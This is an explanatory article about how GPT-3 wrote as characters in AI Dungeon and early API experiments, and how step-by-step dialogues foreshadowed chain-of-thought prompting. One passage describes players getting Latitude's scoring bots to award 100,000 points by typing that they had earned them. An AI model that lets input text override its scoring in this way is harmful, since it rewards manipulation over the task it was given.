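# GPT-3 playing characters: what AI Dungeon players and early prompt writers noticed in 2020 and 2021

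## What were GPT-3 and AI Dungeon in 2020?

In May 2020, OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model, which is a program that predicts text. AI Dungeon is a text adventure game in which a language model writes the story in response to what the player types. From July 2020, its paying subscribers could play with a version of GPT-3, while OpenAI let only approved applicants use the model directly. Over the next year or so, players, hobbyists and alignment researchers (people who study how to make AI systems do what their designers intend) noticed that GPT-3 wrote as whatever character or narrator the preceding text implied. Some came to think that the choice of character also changed how well it answered questions. Most of their evidence is forum posts and game transcripts, which are hard to judge without knowing how the model produced its text and how the game changed the player's input and the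 model's output.

### Predicting one token at a time

GPT-3 handles text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. It was trained on a single task, next-token prediction, in which it assigns a probability to each token that could come next in a text. After "The knight drew his", most of the probability would fall on a few tokens such as "sword" and hardly any on "the". In an interview for *Creating the ever-improvising text adventures of AI Dungeon 2* (Harris, 2020), the game's creator, Nick Walton, explained that this task teaches a model more than grammar because predicting the next word well also requires predicting the next event, for instance that someone who gets stabbed might die.

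To turn a list of probabilities into a story, a program draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, computes a probability for each of 50,257 tokens at every step. In *How to Do Things with Deep Learning Code*, a close reading of the programs behind AI Dungeon and GPT-2, Hua and Raley (2023) prefer the word "sampling" to "writing" because the text is a series of random draws. Each draw also affects the ones after it. A story in which the stranger at the inn lowers his hood and "smiles" will continue differently from one in which he "lunges". So the same prompt (the text a user gives the model to continue) can lead to quite different replies.

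A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature *T*, the program in effect raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At *T* = 0.5 these become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, so the program picks the most probable token more often. At *T* = 2 they become about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19, so it picks the other two more often. At a temperature of zero the program always takes the most probable token, so the reply should be the same every time. This is useful for testing but can ruin a story. Walton told Harris that GPT-2 tended to repeat itself, especially at low temperatures, and one early player of his game kept getting the sentence "You feel strong", whatever action the player tried.

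At ordinary settings, each reply is randomly sampled from many possible ones, and people who share a reply have usually looked at several. Gwern (2020), a pseudonymous writer who spent June 2020 testing GPT-3 on poetry and fiction, estimated that with the right prompt, one completion in five was worth showing, perhaps even one in three. With GPT-2, finding a good poem had taken 50 to 100 attempts.

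The model also has a limited context window, which is the most text it can take into account at once. For GPT-3, this is 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 English words. Earlier events in a story have no influence on the next token once their text falls outside the window, because using the model does not change it and it has no other memory of them.

The original GPT-3 was a base model, meaning that OpenAI had trained it to predict text but not to follow instructions or act as an assistant. Today's chatbots also start as base models, but their developers then train them on example conversations and ratings of their replies until they answer questions and keep to a fairly constant manner. A base model has no such default speaker. If the prompt is a question, the model may continue with an answer or with four more questions, since the web is full of lists of questions. The user has to write the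 beginning of a document in which the wanted text would naturally come next. Gwern called this "prompt programming". One of Gwern's examples is a prompt for getting a simple summary, which introduces the passage by saying that the writer's second grader has asked what it means.

### GPT-3 and who could use it

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) first described GPT-3. The model has 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, about 117 times as many as GPT-2's 1.5 billion. It was trained on 300 billion tokens. Filtered pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, made up 60% of the training mix. Another 22% came from pages that people had linked to on Reddit, and the rest was books and Wikipedia. A collection this broad includes novels, interviews, forum arguments and textbooks, and the training task was the same for all of them.

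Brown and colleagues wanted to show that a model of this size could do many tasks without fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of texts. Instead, they put the task into the prompt, as an instruction or as worked examples, usually 10 to 100, and let the model continue the text without changing its parameters.

Anyone could download GPT-2, but OpenAI kept GPT-3 on its own computers. On 11 June 2020 it opened an API, an interface that let other people's programs send in text and get a continuation back. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for not releasing the model: the API would bring in money for research, few outsiders could afford to run something so large, and the company could cut off people who misused it. The API began as a private beta, and users had to apply to join.

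By late September 2020, OpenAI (2020) had received tens of thousands of applications for access to GPT-3. It refused some people, including Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, two researchers who were publicly sceptical of language models. Douglas Summers-Stay, an acquaintance with access, ran their 157 tests for them that August, as they acknowledge in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (Marcus and Davis, 2020). OpenAI (2021) dropped the waiting list on 18 November 2021, and by then it also offered an "Instruct Series" of models with additional training in following instructions. For most of 2020, people who used GPT-3 were using a base model.

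### The game

Walton was a student at Brigham Young University in Utah when he had the idea for AI Dungeon at a programming contest in March 2019. According to 50 Years of Text Games' *2019*, he had recently taken up Dungeons & Dragons, a tabletop game in which one person, the dungeon master, makes up what happens in response to what the other players try. Walton wanted a program that could do the dungeon master's job. His first version used a small GPT-2 and offered the player a menu of four actions. The model also generated these actions, and they were often gibberish.

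In November 2019 OpenAI released the full GPT-2. Walton fine-tuned it on text from ChooseYourStory, a website where amateurs publish interactive choose-your-own-adventure stories. *Here Be Dragons*, a short news item, reports that he used 30 megabytes of text. He also replaced the menu with an empty line where players could type anything. In AI Dungeon (2019), his launch post of 5 December, he promised that any action a player could put into words would work. The game had 100,000 players within a week. Each session began with a download of several gigabytes, which ran up a bill of $50,000 in three days, so Walton took the game offline until volunteers found a cheaper way to distribute it. He then founded a company, Latitude, with his brother Alan. By February 2020 more than a million people had played.

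Latitude was one of the first companies to get GPT-3, and in July 2020 it gave subscribers a version called Dragon. Walton's announcement for AI Dungeon describes several weeks of work with OpenAI, including fine-tuning on data from the game. According to Gwern, ordinary API users could not fine-tune the model at the time. Dragon cost $10 a month, according to Publishers Weekly's *AI Storytelling Game May Expand Publishing's Horizons* (2020), and new subscribers could try it free for a week.

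### A turn of play

50 Years of Text Games reprints part of a Dragon game in which the player, looking for a magical book, has knocked at a locked door, and a voice behind it has asked what the book is for. The player chooses the "do" input, meant for actions, and types "tell them I am a humble seeker of knowledge". The game puts this into the second person, which it uses for single-player stories, and marks it with an angle bracket, so the text now ends "You tell them you are a humble seeker of knowledge." The game then sends the recent part of the story, ending with this sentence, to the model, which continues it token by token.

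In the continuation, the voice belongs to a library guard who will let the player pass only after a challenge. The player asks what the challenge is. The game converts that line too and adds it to the text, and the model then writes that the guard proposes a game of chess and opens the door.

The guard existed only as a few sentences in the story so far. No one at Latitude had written him, and the game's program had no separate record of him. He stayed a guard on the next turn because the game sent those sentences back to the model. For the observations of 2020, a character is a speaker whose words the model writes, which includes both the guard and the unnamed narrator who describes the door.

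Besides "do", the game has a "say" input for speech and a "story" input for narration. The examples below come from the game's current help pages: AI Dungeon's *The Do Mode*, Latitude's *Playing AI Dungeon* and AI Dungeon's *What is the Story mode and how do I use it?*. In the transcripts from 2019 and 2020, the game handles "do" and "story" inputs as it does in these examples.

| Input | The player types | The model receives |
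|---|---|---|
| do | My heart hurts. | > Your heart hurts. |
| say | Where in the world did you come from? | > You say, "Where in the world did you come from?" |
| story | Gilbert gives you the stink-eye across the tavern. | The same sentence, unchanged |

With "story", the player could write the narrator's lines, or start another character's speech and let the model finish it. The game treated this text exactly like the model's own output, so the model continued a single text regardless of who had written each part.

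The game also removed any unfinished sentence from the end of a reply. The player could undo a turn, rewrite the model's words, or discard a reply and generate a new one from the same text, which players called re-rolling. The finished story doesn't show the discarded replies, so a reader can't tell whether a reply was the first attempt or the tenth unless the player says so.

Long games didn't fit in the context window. The GPT-2 version sent the model the opening of the story and the last ten inputs, according to *Here Be Dragons*. Dragon used only about the last 1,000 tokens, half of what GPT-3 could take in. Players could pin a few facts, such as a name or a quest, for the game to send every time, so that the model would still receive them after the text that introduced them was no longer sent.

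### Why people tested GPT-3 through a fantasy game

New players chose from a list of settings, such as fantasy or zombies, each with an opening prepared by Latitude. A "custom" option let players write their own. One user explains how to do this in a comment on *You can probably amplify GPT3 directly*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The steps are to start a single-player game, choose option six and paste in the prompt.

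Players could write a custom opening with no dungeon in it, such as the start of an interview with Gandhi, and the model would continue with Gandhi's answers. Soon after the 2019 launch, one player adapted the launch post's description of AI Dungeon into an opening that began "You are AIDungeon2", then played as the game itself and chose gaining self-awareness as the first action.

After July 2020, anyone with $10 could use this option to enter their own text into a version of GPT-3. A blogger at Zappable turned to the game on 23 July because the API was closed, and asked it the kind of questions people use to tell a machine from a human (*GPT-3*, 2020). The answers were disappointing until the blogger found out that Dragon was not the default model and had to be switched on. Kaj Sotala, who had written on the risks of advanced AI, had tried the older game and found that it became incoherent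 very quickly. In *GPT-3 space opera* (2020), he called Dragon's replies "scary" because much of the time they fitted whatever he typed.

On 2 August 2020, Walton (2020) wrote on Twitter that a number of people were using AI Dungeon to test GPT-3's abilities. He warned that this was a poor test because Dragon differed in several ways from the plain model. Someone replied that they were seeing more demonstrations of GPT-3 from AI Dungeon than from the official API. Transcripts from that summer labelled "GPT-3" may come from either AI Dungeon or the API, and the people who posted them did not always say which.

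## What did people see when GPT-3 played a character?

### When the prompt gave little more than a name

Gwern had needed to fine-tune GPT-2 to get text in a chosen style, and expected to have to fine-tune GPT-3 to make it write like Gwern. But in June 2020, when prompted through OpenAI's API with the line "A new essay by Gwern Branwen (gwern.net):", GPT-3 wrote what Gwern called "an uncanny simulacrum of myself" without fine-tuning. The same line worked with the names of Scott Alexander and Paul Graham, two essayists with a lot of writing online. Gwern mentions this in passing, doesn't say how many attempts were made, and was the only judge of the likeness.

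Gwern guessed that each of the many other samples published that month was about the better of two attempts. Gwern threw out weak passages and generated new ones, mostly without rewriting the model's words, but kept changing the prompts and settings. Gwern also estimated that one completion in three to five was worth showing. The two estimates are hard to reconcile, so both are only rough figures.

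Asking directly for an imitation often failed. Gwern gave the model a summary of the first Harry Potter book and asked for it again in the style of Ernest Hemingway, but the model copied the summary word for word. When Gwern asked for a "terse, manly, hardboiled" Hemingway, the model produced a string of obscene one-line verdicts on classic novels, as if continuing a page of short, hostile reviews. Gwern finally succeeded by writing the first few sentences of a grim Hemingway parody. The model finished the passage and then went on to other authors. Its Jane Austen parody contains the phrase "a broken Harry is in want of a book", its Yeats parody is in verse, and its George Orwell parody is only the first sentence of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, unchanged.

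Gwern repeatedly saw GPT-3 recite a writer's actual words, and this was more likely the more often people had quoted that writer. Gwern never got a new version of Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky" at any setting, even after adding lines in which the monster wins.

The magician and novelist Andrew Mayne used the same ability to build AI|Writer, a service that let people email a historical or fictional figure and get a letter back. According to AI Channels, the project behind it, the characters did not remember earlier letters. Mayne evidently asked Newton and Leibniz more than once about their quarrel over who invented calculus. Slashdot's *AI Site Claims Simulated Conversations With Famous Dead Scientists* quotes his finding that Newton "almost always insists that he invented Calculus alone", while Leibniz sometimes claimed it and sometimes stayed vague. In one reply, Leibniz threatened to kill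 Mayne if Mayne tried to take the credit himself. Mayne gives no numbers, but "almost always" is better evidence of the typical reply than a single transcript would be.

Even the letters the service chose as examples contain mistakes. In one, Ada Lovelace, the nineteenth-century mathematician, tells Mayne that people of his generation like to shorten the names of historical figures. She then gives the same name twice in her example, saying that they now say "Leonardo" instead of "Leonardo".

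Other users added a sentence or two of introduction. In *einstein gpt3*, maraoz, a computer scientist from Argentina, presented the text as the transcript of a conversation and introduced both speakers, describing Albert Einstein in a line like one from an encyclopaedia. The model then wrote Einstein's side.

Lsusr, a writer on the forum LessWrong, left an unusually good record of how much selection went into such an interview. In 2021 lsusr used OpenAI's own interface to interview a simulated Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and the dangers of advanced AI and whose style many of the forum's readers know well. Lsusr first told the character that he was a simulation. The character agreed, and soon repeated three times in a row that he was not the real Yudkowsky. The two then discussed how to write intelligent characters, and whether cognitive biases are only "temporary scaffolding"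 for better tools of thought. The character was less reliable on biography, tracing his Harry Potter fan fiction to a bad mood in late 2001, though the real Yudkowsky began publishing it in 2010. At the end, lsusr invited the character to break out of the simulation. He answered that the only way out was for lsusr to kill him. When lsusr said goodbye, he replied "You are killing me", a sentence he had already said three times. This may be drama, or the repetition that these models tended to fall into.

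Some readers thought the interview was too good for GPT-3 to have written, and one asked how many replies lsusr had thrown away. Lsusr had not counted, but said it was rarely more than ten for one reply and never close to a hundred. Sometimes the first reply was good enough, and sometimes lsusr kept half of a reply and generated the rest again. Rewording the prompt mattered more than discarding replies. GPT-3 once wrote the economist Robin Hanson into the conversation without being prompted to, and lsusr cut him out.

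Lsusr had not kept the rejected replies, so generated five new ones to each of two lines from the interview and posted all ten. The five answers to the opening greeting are passable, and one of them, "Let's get this over with, then", is rather good. The answers to a remark about cognitive biases are much more uneven. One is just "Yes." Another is a long speech that calls the grand unified theory of rationality correct but useless, recommends a book without naming it, and ends by doubting that reason persuades anyone, although the real Yudkowsky has spent much of his career trying to persuade people by reasoning. None of these five is as neat as the reply in the published interview, but none of the ten drops the character. This small sample suggests that selection greatly improved the character's replies but did little to keep GPT-3 in character.

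A commenter in the same thread proposed measuring selection in bits. If the user splits the model's possible continuations into two equally likely halves, choosing one half adds one bit, and tossing a coin between them adds none. Steering the model into a particular quarter of what it might have written therefore adds two bits. Nobody can calculate the figure for lsusr's interview without a count of discarded replies.

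### Characters who turned up in the game

In AI Dungeon, a character could appear without the player naming anyone. Sotala opened a July 2020 game on Dragon with a few sentences of space opera, in which the player is a prince of the Sixth Imperial Starfleet, sent out eighty years ago to settle new worlds. The prince wakes to alarms and calls up a report on his wristcom. Sotala stopped mid-sentence, after the word "you", and the model continued with an officer reporting an unidentified ship. When Sotala hailed the ship, a man in a red uniform appeared on the screen, grinned, and introduced himself as Captain Gruz of the space marines.

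The prince was suspicious, so Sotala had him ask his ship's computer about the captain's vessel. No computer had spoken in the story before, and the model gave this one a voice quite unlike the captain's. It says "One moment" and then lists a crew of a captain, a first sergeant, three lieutenants and 187 marines. Gruz is less reliable about the plot. He first puts his marines at the prince's command, but a few turns later he tells the prince that he has orders to assist the marines.

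Sotala says he left most replies alone and sometimes asked the model to write more. A couple of times he cut lines from the end of a reply, usually where the model had started to describe what his own character, the prince, did next. Some of these lines remain in the transcript, where the prince twice questions Gruz in words that Sotala never typed. The model was continuing a story in which the prince was one more character. Sotala chose the excerpt from one of several games.

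Other players wanted characters who could do a job. In Marginal Revolution's *GPT-3, etc*, a reader of that economics blog describes someone on Reddit who had used custom openings to make Dragon write code and poetry, teach pharmacology, and translate between English, French and Chinese. The translator's instruction was to "balance the intent of the author with artistic liberty", much as a publisher might instruct a person. Another player had talked with the model about what it was like to be an AI. The reader suggested that textbooks might one day date the first general AI to 2020 or 2021, but also wrote "If the author is to be believed". The account is second-hand and leaves out how many attempts failed, so it is better evidence of what players were trying than of how well it worked.

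Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who posts on LessWrong as TurnTrout, kept a closer record, noting where he had re-rolled. In a custom game on Dragon, he interviewed a character called Hawking, after the physicist Stephen Hawking. His best-known questions are about a bullet fired straight up, with no air resistance, in a world where gravity switches off for good after a certain time. Turner did not re-roll any of the answers below.

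| Gravity acts for | Hawking's answer | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| no time at all | The bullet never comes back | Yes |
| ever | It falls to the ground | Yes |
| the first three seconds | It never comes back | Yes |
| the first five minutes | It never comes back | No |
| the first five minutes (asked again) | It falls down | Yes |
| two minutes and one second | It falls down | Yes, for almost any gun |
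| the first three minutes | It never comes back | No |

The correct answers depend on the bullet's speed. Gravity slows a rising bullet by about 9.8 metres per second every second. If the bullet is still rising when gravity stops, it keeps rising forever, and if it has already started to fall, it comes down. In three seconds it loses only about 29 metres per second, and even an old musket fires faster than that. In five minutes it would lose about 2,940 metres per second, which is faster than any gun can fire it.

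Two of the correct answers deserve little credit. Hawking got the five-minute question right only after Turner told him his first answer was wrong, which left only one other answer. He was also right that the bullet in the three-second case escapes, but when Turner asked why, Hawking said that after three seconds it leaves the influence of gravity, which only restates what he was asked to explain.

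Turner asked how long gravity would have to last for the bullet to fall back, and Hawking gave a surprising answer of about two minutes. Turner worked out that this would stop a bullet fired at 1,176 metres per second, which is about the speed of the fastest modern rifles. Hawking then said that a bullet under gravity for three minutes would never return, which contradicts the limit he had just given. A person who had reached two minutes by reasoning about speed would be unlikely to have made that mistake, so the model may have produced a plausible length of time without calculating it.

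GPT-3's Hawking also had a manner of speaking. When asked why a bullet falls, he replied "Because... gravity... duh." Turner hadn't asked for the pauses or the "duh" in the questions. Pauses like these occur throughout the first interview, perhaps because the real Hawking spoke slowly through a speech synthesiser, but the "duh" is harder to trace to him.

On other subjects, Hawking gave sensible answers about as often as odd ones. He said that a fire underwater would go out for lack of oxygen, but at first he said the same of a fire in a forest, and Turner had to re-roll twice to get a correct answer. He said that bright pink giraffes would find it hard to hide, and that trees would spread as fewer giraffes ate them. On another attempt at that question, he just said "What?" He never got a simple sum about birthday cakes right, however often Turner re-rolled. When Turner asked about cats without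 friction, one reply came from someone called Cecilia, who complained that it was all "getting a bit silly" before answering.

In another interview, Turner changed the character to "GPT-3, an extremely intelligent chatbot" and asked what would happen if the clouds over New York turned to solid lead. The chatbot accused him of lying. Turner later added a note to his post explaining that AI Dungeon was then using GPT-2 for the first reply in a custom game, so GPT-3 may not have written that reply.

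### Characters made from a description and a few lines

Users could also write a character deliberately. OpenAI's interface included a ready-made opening for a conversation with an AI assistant described as helpful, creative, clever and very friendly, and Gwern adapted it for several tests. When Gwern asked how long its hair was, the assistant answered, "My hair is zero feet long." In another conversation, Gwern called the assistant "Grandma" and asked for a folk tale. It told one about a cat who visits the sun and then, in the same turn, added, "You're so cute, Grandma. I love you." The model had written the listener's reply as well as the story, much as it had written the prince's questions for Sotala.

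The artist Jason Rohrer built the website Project December in 2020 on GPT-2 and GPT-3. Visitors paid $5 for 1,000 credits to spend on conversations with its "personality matrices". They could also make a new matrix by writing an opening paragraph and some sample replies, then try it out, adjust it and share it (Mitchell, 2021, *Repetition and Defamiliarization in AI Dungeon and Project December*).

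Project December's users, unlike AI Dungeon's players, could do little but type the next line. They chose how many credits to spend on a character before they started and could not add more later. As the credits ran out, the character's text became increasingly garbled until it "died". A conversation on Project December should therefore be closer to a typical run of replies than a re-rolled game, though its author may have adjusted the opening many times beforehand. Rohrer wrote that in a quick exchange with GPT-3, "there really are no seams showing". Mitchell describes Rohrer's account of his own conversations as partly fictionalised.

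Some users asked for a way to add credits when a character was dying, so that the conversation could continue. Rohrer settled instead on a "kill" command, which would end a dull conversation early and recover the unused credits. One user suggested that the character should get last words. Rohrer planned to insert a stage direction into the dialogue saying that the human kills the computer, then have the model write the computer's next line. He did not need to write rules for how a dying machine behaves, because a final speech was a likely continuation of text that described a killing. Mitchell compares the effect to the scene in *2001: A Space Odyssey* in which the computer HAL pleads as an astronaut shuts it down.

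At Latitude, personalities came out of an attempt to keep score in AI Dungeon. Over a weekend in early December 2020, staff tried to get GPT-3 to turn game events into points. They wrote a few sample moves, each followed by a short analysis and a score. They included the analysis because the model seemed to judge moves better when it gave a reason first. When they noticed that the reasons were entertaining, they added the analysis to the game.

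One of these scorers, SantaBot, was supposed to reward Christmas cheer. Latitude's *How We Accidentally Gave our Bots Their Personalities* (2021) prints two of its first sample moves, and both lose points. In one, the player lifts a car and saves everyone, but loses four points with the comment that they should have trained more. SantaBot's own comments were just as grudging. When told that the staff were writing a blog post about their bots, it replied that they should have written a book, and deducted two points. JudgeBot declined to write about itself, and KillBot's whole analysis was "Must exterminate". Latitude later added samples in which the player earned points by helping orphans, to make SantaBot less judgemental.

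SantaBot's temper came from the sample moves, where Latitude had put the grumbling. The staff had meant the samples to show the model how to score a move, but the model also picked up their tone and applied it to events that no sample mentioned. Players exploited this copying by typing on every move that they got 100,000 points. The bots eventually started to award that many, so Latitude capped the gain at 20 points a move. The evidence is a handful of funny lines that Latitude chose for a post about its own product, but the post prints the sample moves beside them, so readers can check where the tone came from.

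### Narrators nobody had described

Sometimes the prompt did not describe a speaker at all. Gwern wanted new versions of famous poems, but after a title and a poet's name the model often recited the original, a difficulty that Gwern explains in a passage reproduced by New Savanna (2020). Gwern therefore put a heading above the title: "Transformer AI poetry: Poetry classics as reimagined and rewritten by an artificial intelligence." (A transformer is the type of neural network that GPT-3 is.)

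Gwern asked for poems by an AI. The model wrote new poems, then the sort of text that might follow them on a web page, including explanations of how neural networks work. Although Gwern had not mentioned critics, it also wrote discussions in which eminent researchers, including the sceptic Gary Marcus, argued that such networks would never truly learn or be creative.

After one imitation of E. E. Cummings, the text turns into something like a comment section. A reader thinks the AI "did not do too bad" but finds it unsettling to see a famous poem plagiarised. Further down, someone claims to have written six years earlier about computers rewriting old poems, suspects the whole thing could be "a clever hack", and says the authors should be ashamed if they had read that post. Another sample under the same heading contains no verse, only a list of ten poems with posting dates in September and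 October 2018, before GPT-3 existed, and a link to the source code.

When Gwern's prompt presented the poems as the work of contemporary poets, the model also supplied the poets' names. One poem, "The Universe Is a Glitch", appeared under the name Mike Jonas, and its speaker is a vast machine whose circuits are failing. On other attempts, the same title appeared with different names, once with a credit to the *New Statesman* of June 2012. While trying similar prompts, Gwern cut the last two lines from a poem and had the model continue from there. One continuation was a blogger's note saying that the poem answered a challenge from "the lovely and talented Ashley".

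The model could also write as a person who looked down on programs like it. Gwern included a paragraph by GPT-3 in a discussion of its weaknesses and revealed only afterwards that GPT-3 had written it. In the paragraph, GPT-3 wrote that AI programs can win at chess and Go but will never think for themselves or feel what "we mere humans can feel". Humans had written nearly all the paragraphs like this published by 2020, so a model trained to predict text would naturally continue one in a human's voice.

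In all these cases the user left most of the character unwritten. Mayne did not ask for a brusque Newton, and Sotala did not mention marines or a grinning captain in the opening. The model needed only a name, a genre or a heading to fill in a temper, a way of speaking and often a past, true or not. The closest to an exception is SantaBot, because Latitude had written SantaBot's complaints into the samples, though without intending to create a character.

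The user also kept shaping the character after the prompt. When Gruz claimed that the prince had orders to assist the marines, Sotala had the prince ask on whose authority. The model generated Gruz's reply, which was that the order came from the Emperor himself.

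## Why did arithmetic improve when a character explained each step?

Brown and colleagues found that, with worked examples in the prompt, GPT-3 could add two-digit numbers almost without fail but solved only about 80% of three-digit additions and 29% of two-digit multiplications. In July 2020, AI Dungeon players found that a character who failed a problem when asked for just the answer could often solve it when asked to explain each step.

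### Sums with a wolf goddess

The players posted in a thread about AI Dungeon on 4chan, an anonymous message board. One of them tried sums on Holo, a wolf goddess from the Japanese series *Spice and Wolf*. Another used Lilly, a schoolgirl from the romance game *Katawa Shoujo*. Gwern later listed both sets of posts in a bibliography, the *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory*, along with two tweets of 17 July by a user called kleptid. In one, kleptid wrote that GPT-3 also seemed able to learn a brute-force loop, checking possible answers one by one.

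Gwern's *NN Inner Monologue* (2021) outlines these games. If the player asked for a product outright, the model usually wrote a wrong number. The player then turned the problem into a conversation and coaxed the character through it one step at a time. The model wrote each step as dialogue in Holo's manner, so the text read as a scene in which a clever wolf explains a calculation to her companion, and the final answer was often right.

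A screenshot of a correct answer is weak evidence, since the player may have re-rolled until one appeared. If GPT-3 gets 29% of two-digit products right without showing any working, a player who allows it three independent tries has about a 64% chance of seeing at least one right answer (1 − 0.71³). The evidence that the steps helped therefore comes mostly from later experiments, which also counted the failures.

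### Robertson's list of numbers

A fuller record from the same month is *You can probably amplify GPT3 directly*, in which Zachary Robertson tried to get Dragon to add up a list of numbers. "Amplify" is a term from alignment research for making a system more capable by having copies of it work on parts of a question. Robertson kept the default temperature, cut each reply off at the end of an answer, and noted any re-rolls. He dealt with the model's mistakes inside the conversation. The text labels the questioner Q and the answerer A, without naming a character.

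Robertson began by asking how to sum a list recursively, which means repeating one small step on an ever shorter list. The answerer said that the first step was an empty list, agreed that one should take an item out of this list, and did not admit that the program would crash until Robertson asked how that could work. Its next method started with a result of zero and kept adding the result to itself, which leaves it at zero. Robertson commented "This is good", which seems too favorable. The answerer then proposed cutting the list in half and, when he asked for another way to split it, into three parts. The plan that finally worked was to take off the first number, add it to a running total and repeat. It came largely from Robertson, who put the main step as a question, to which the answerer replied "Exactly!"

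The model did better on the small steps. Given the list 7, 4, 9, the answerer correctly named the first number and then the rest of the list. On the next list the answerer, though it was only called A, asked irritably, "Am I supposed to implement everything?" The model then wrote Robertson's question as well as the right answer.

Robertson then split the job between two sessions in separate tabs. One took the first number off the list, and the other added it to the total. Partway through, the model generated a comment that it had been "an awesome idea to build my own program". For the list 9, 3, 4, 5, the running totals were 9, 12, 16 and 21, all correct, though Robertson had to re-roll two replies that weren't answers.

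The success was modest, since the hardest sum in the adding session was 16 plus 5. Robertson chose the order of the steps, moved the numbers from one tab to the other and knew when to stop. The post doesn't include an attempt at 9 + 3 + 4 + 5 in a single step, so it can't show that splitting up the sum helped. One reader expected people to pass around the transcripts in which the human's share of the work was hardest to see, but thought there was only a little of that here.

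The model had more trouble with larger numbers. In one run, it added 38 to 455, got 483 and wrote that it had remembered to carry. Robertson explained that 8 plus 5 is 13 and that the answer should be 493. The model then got two harder-looking sums right, 278 + 56 and 245 + 76, without showing any working. But when it wrote out its steps for 115 + 23, which needs no carrying, it carried a 1 and got 1,241. Robertson concluded that it had "almost learned to carry" and then overdone it.

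Others had trouble repeating the experiment. One reader pasted in Robertson's opening question, and the model first made the question longer and then suggested a function called recursive_sum(), as if someone had already written it. Robertson advised adding an "A:" after the question so that the model would continue with an answer. He had almost quit several times himself, and he thought the reader had given up too early. "You can teach it", he wrote. That is fair advice for getting a result, but it makes the claim hard to test, because any failure can be blamed on stopping too soon.

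### Why writing the steps down helps

GPT-3 passes the text through the same 96 layers once to choose each token, so it does as much calculation to write "the" as to write the answer to a multiplication. Gwern wrote that the model can therefore solve a problem in one go only if the whole solution fits into one pass. If the problem has several steps that depend on one another, the model may run out of layers before it finishes, even if it could do each step separately.

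One way to calculate 17 × 24 is to work out 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, then add them to get 408. If the prompt ends in "17 × 24 =", the model has to produce 408, or at least its first digit, immediately. Even the first digit depends on the final addition, since it changes from 3 to 4 when 68 is added to 340. If the model first writes "17 times 20 is 340", it can use several passes on that product alone. The written steps then act as working memory, like a person's scrap paper, because the 340 is in the text and available to every later pass.

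Gwern also uses simple arithmetic to show why accuracy at each step matters so much. If a problem has *n* steps, the model gets each step right with probability *P*, and one mistake ruins the answer, then the chance of a correct answer is *P* to the power *n*. With five steps, a model that is right 90% of the time at each step gets the correct answer about 59% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds about 95% of the time.

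| Chance of getting one step right | All of 5 steps right | All of 10 steps right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% |

Writing out the steps makes each one easier, which raises *P*, and a small rise in *P* makes a correct final answer much more likely. Gwern guesses that getting from 59% to 95% by making the model bigger might take a model more than ten times the size. Small models gained little from the trick, probably because they make so many mistakes at each step (see the top row) that a long explanation only gives them more chances to go wrong.

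The formula doesn't account for the player, who could catch mistakes along the way. If the model is right 90% of the time at each step and the player notices and repairs half of the errors, each step ends up right 95% of the time, and all five steps are right about 77% of the time. Robertson made this kind of repair when he told the model that 0 plus 4 is not 5. Part of the improvement in the 2020 dialogues probably came from such corrections, which a player who knows the answer can give unintentionally by sounding doubtful.

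Besides the missing steps, the way GPT-3 reads numbers also made it bad at sums. It reads them as tokens, so it may receive a long number in irregular chunks of several digits. Gwern found that arithmetic improved "enormously" when people put commas into the numbers, a change that adds no reasoning.

### Was it the character or the steps?

The model didn't write out the steps unasked, even though they helped so much. Gwern's explanation is that people rarely show their working in the kind of text GPT-3 learned from. A number is likely to come after "17 × 24 =", so the model guesses one. To get the working, the user needs a prompt in which somebody would have a reason to show it.

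Holo supplied that reason, because when one character asks another to explain a sum, an explanation is the natural next line. The conversation also breaks the problem into short turns and lets the player object. But the dialogues changed all of this at once, so we can't tell from them whether Holo herself was needed.

In 2020, other users were already getting GPT-3 to write out its reasoning without her. Robertson's answerer had no name or history. A user called blixt found it helpful to have GPT-3 add an "internal monologue" in parentheses, according to the title of another entry in Gwern's directory. Latitude's scoring bots also produced reasons before the score.

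Two papers from 2022 tested the steps without a character. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) put eight worked examples before each question and wrote out the intermediate steps in each example, which they called a "chain of thought". On GSM8K, a collection of school word problems, Google's largest language model, PaLM, went from 18% correct with ordinary examples to 57% with the steps included. They also ran two controls on a smaller model. In one, the model wrote a row of dots before the answer, which gave it more tokens but no working. In the other, the model gave the answer first and the explanation afterwards. Neither did better than ordinary examples, so the gain came from writing the steps before the answer.

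In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022), Kojima, Gu, Reid and colleagues dropped the examples too. They began the model's answer with "Let's think step by step", and accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. They also tried other openings on MultiArith. "Let's think like a detective step by step", which is about as close as they came to a character, got 70.3%, and "Don't think. Just feel." got 18.8%, about the same as using no opening. So the steps accounted for the gain, and the hint of a detective, if it did anything, lowered accuracy by about eight points.

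These results don't fully explain what happened in AI Dungeon. Kojima and colleagues' main tests used a later version of GPT-3 that had been trained to follow instructions, so a plain instruction was enough. Dragon was tuned for telling stories, so a story may well have been the easiest way to get an explanation from it. A character was therefore one way to get the steps, and later models could produce them without one for this kind of problem.

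### Who had the idea first?

Chains of thought later became central to the industry, and developers now train models to write long ones before answering, so people have argued over who should get the credit. In April 2026 *The Atlantic* published Alex Reisner's article "How 4chan Gamers Accidentally Invented AI Reasoning". Gwern's *NN Inner Monologue* gives a similar account, in which AI Dungeon players and users of OpenAI's API discovered the trick in July 2020 and GPT-3 enthusiasts discussed it widely. According to Gwern, others then "rediscovered" it several times, first the volunteer research group EleutherAI and later academic groups that called it "scratchpad" or "chain-of-thought".

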